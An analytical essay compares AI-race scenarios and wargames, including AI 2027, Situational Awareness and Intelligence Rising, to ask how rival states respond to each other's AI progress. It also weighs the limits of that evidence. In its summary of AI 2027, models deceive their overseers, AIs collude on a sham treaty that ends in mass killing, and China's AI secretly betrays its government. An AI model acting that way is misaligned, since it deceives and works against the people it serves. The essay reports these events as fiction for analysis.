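In the scenario described in TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 scenario could superintelligence arrive by 2027 and what happens next* (2025), China's giant site holds millions of chips, about as much computing power as a single top American laboratory has. China builds the site because it knows it is falling behind. It learns this mostly from spies, public models and its own chip shortage, and hardly at all from watching American construction.

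The United States, which is in the lead, is the first to attempt sabotage. After the theft of Agent-2, the American president authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has cut the site off from outside networks. Washington later plans to bomb Chinese data centers if the United States seems likely to lose its lead. These events are invented, but they fit Burdette and Demelash's finding that a state may be more likely to attack to keep its own advantage than to stop another state from gaining one.

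In the scenario, robot factories appear only in 2028. Both countries set up special economic zones for them, and planners expect output to reach a million robots a month by the middle of that year. In a September 2025 interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo said a company with superintelligent AI might start by buying or converting car factories, since cars and robots use similar parts. Until there were enough robots, it would hire millions of people to work under AI direction, as Davidson and Hadshar also expect.

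By the time the factories appear, each government already knows that the other has superintelligent AI, and any chance to stop it has passed. If the software comes first, as *AI 2027* assumes, the factories are the least useful part of a surge for timing a response, even though they are the most visible.

The story splits in October 2027, when a committee of company executives and American officials must decide whether to stop using a model that appears to be deceiving them. China is only a couple of months behind. In one ending, they keep using the model. The two countries' AI systems encourage an arms race and then propose a treaty, under which a jointly designed AI replaces both systems. The treaty is a sham that serves the AIs, and the new system kills nearly everyone in 2030.

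In the other ending, the Americans slow down, pool their companies' computing power and build an AI that obeys them. China's AI is secretly disloyal to its government. In 2028 it makes a deal with the stronger American AI, trading its cooperation for resources in distant space.

In both endings, two armed robot economies sign a treaty and avoid war with each other. But superintelligent AIs negotiate the treaty, and in both cases an AI cheats its own side. The scenario therefore gives little reason to expect that human leaders who could see each other's factories would agree to one. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that leaders on both sides would often want an arrangement, but each would fear that the other had an unmonitored data center running self-improving AI. Inspectors would have to track nearly all the world's AI chips, so that any hidden site was too small to matter. Epoch AI's public record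 covers far less than that.

### A bargain from strength

Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness (2024) also predicts a deal, but only after the leader has almost won. Its military argument starts from the 1991 Gulf War, in which, by Aschenbrenner's figures, the American-led coalition had a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years and lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000 Iraqi ones. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could open a similar gap in a few years, and that an industrial explosion would let the leader produce the new weapons in huge numbers.

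In this account, China sees the giant computing clusters, steals American research and races. Once it is clear that the United States will win decisively, Washington offers not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits. China accepts because it sees that it has no better option. Aschenbrenner wants the offer made partly to prevent a last desperate attempt at sabotage.

The weak point of this plan is its timing. A rival that has just become certain of losing has the strongest motive to attack while it still can, and runners-up in Intelligence Rising often did so at about that stage. An earlier offer would be safer, but the leader would be less confident that it could make one without risking its lead. The first run of the *AI 2027* game is more encouraging, since China accepted an American proposal when it was in a weak position. But that proposal asked both sides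 to stop, while Aschenbrenner's would let the United States finish.

RAND's How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations (2025) sets out eight possible futures. RAND's newsletter describes three of them:

- In "Cold War 2", many developers build AGI, and America's rivals gain from it, especially China.
- In "The New '90s", development is centralized and the United States pulls ahead, with others trailing behind.
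- In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to stop developing AGI.

The first two focus more on who ends up with power than on how a rival reacts along the way. In the third, restraint comes from an accident rather than from seeing a rival's buildup. This agrees with the game-theory models, in which countries hold back mainly because they share a danger.

### Forecasts that events have overtaken

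Some of these forecasts are old enough to check. Aschenbrenner made a very good forecast about the size of AI clusters, which rivals can photograph. He expected the largest cluster of about 2026 to draw roughly one gigawatt and have the computing power of about a million H100 chips, and Colossus 2 has now passed both figures.

*AI 2027* has been less accurate about China. In its scenario, Beijing starts merging its AI companies in mid-2026 and builds a site with enough power for the largest cluster in the world. As of December 2026, China's leading developers are still separate companies, and one of them, Moonshot, lets anyone download the weights of its best model. Huawei's campus at Horinger has about 5.5 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Among released models, though, the best Chinese one is only about three months behind, half the gap in the scenario.

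A single American leader also looks doubtful, since Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. A later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, starts from a four-way race in early 2027. Several leaders would make a rival's task harder, because the rival would have to watch, steal from or bargain with more than one of them.

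Expectations about the speed of AI progress have shifted back and forth. When Kokotajlo spoke to Rodriguez, his median forecast for AGI was 2029. One reason was a METR study in which AI assistants slowed experienced programmers down. At the time, the length of coding task that AI could complete was doubling about every six months. METR now puts that doubling time at about 3.6 months, and Kokotajlo's forecasts have moved earlier again. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, partly to startle players, but the game's pace proved more accurate than their expectations.

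### Talks, racing, sabotage or war

The table compares what followed when one side learned of the other's progress.

| Exercise or scenario | How the rival learned | What followed | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Published research or hacking | Racing and theft in most games, attacks in quite a few, late talks that usually failed | Players, with rules and dice |
| Two Moonshots | Intelligence reports | Advice to race from some players and to talk from others | Players, on the American side only |
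| Pause proposed by the United States | Players knew China was behind | Agreement | Players with assigned attitudes |
| Pause proposed by China | Players knew China was behind | No agreement; missile strikes on data centers | Players with assigned attitudes |
| Situational Awareness | Visible clusters and spying | Racing and theft, then talks on American terms | Author |
| *AI 2027* | Mostly spying | Theft, racing and failed American sabotage, then a treaty between AIs | Authors |

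Racing is the most common response, and both players and authors chose it. Theft is a close second. They differed more on war: players often attacked, while both sets of authors let the rivals reach a settlement first. The authors may have judged human leaders to be more cautious than players, or they may have needed the two countries to survive long enough for the story they wanted to tell.

These attacks are a poor guide to how a rival would respond to economic growth, because all the games build toward a single endpoint. In Intelligence Rising, the runner-up can tell that the leader will complete its AI on the next turn, so it has an obvious last moment to attack. A rival watching robot factories multiply would have no such moment. None of the games gives players figures on machine tools, steel or electricity and asks when they would act.

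### Few runs and no real stakes

Six runs can't rule out much. If an outcome never occurs in n independent runs, the highest rate at which it might still occur, allowing a one-in-twenty chance of being wrong, is:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a response never appears in six runs, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its true rate is 39 percent, so a response that nobody recommended in Two Moonshots could still be common. For 43 runs, as in Intelligence Rising, the limit is about 7 percent. In nearly every game of Intelligence Rising, the facilitator offered teams the choice of delaying their final AI because of imminent safety concerns, and no team took it. This is fairly firm evidence that teams rarely choose to delay, but only for the kind of people who play the game.

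The players were mostly Western. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, 7 in the United States, 7 in four other countries and 8 entirely online. None took place in China. The facilitators found that players were much more comfortable portraying Western governments and companies than Chinese ones. When a "Chinese" team invaded Taiwan or cheated on a treaty, it showed what Europeans and Americans expected China to do. In at least 25 of the games, more than half of the players also worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Players from other fields might be less convinced that advanced AI would let the winner take everything, the belief that makes an attack seem worthwhile.

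The games are also thinly documented. Gruetzemacher and colleagues worked from written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, they relied on the memories of three facilitators, who had also designed the game and wrote up the results.

Wargame players lose nothing themselves when their country loses, which could make them more reckless than real leaders, but it doesn't always. In a 2018 study of American wargames from the Cold War, the political scientist Reid Pauly found that senior officials were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons even in play. They had spent years thinking about what such weapons would do. Few officials have thought for as long about an AI growth surge, so their reactions in a two-hour exercise may change considerably once they have had more time to think.
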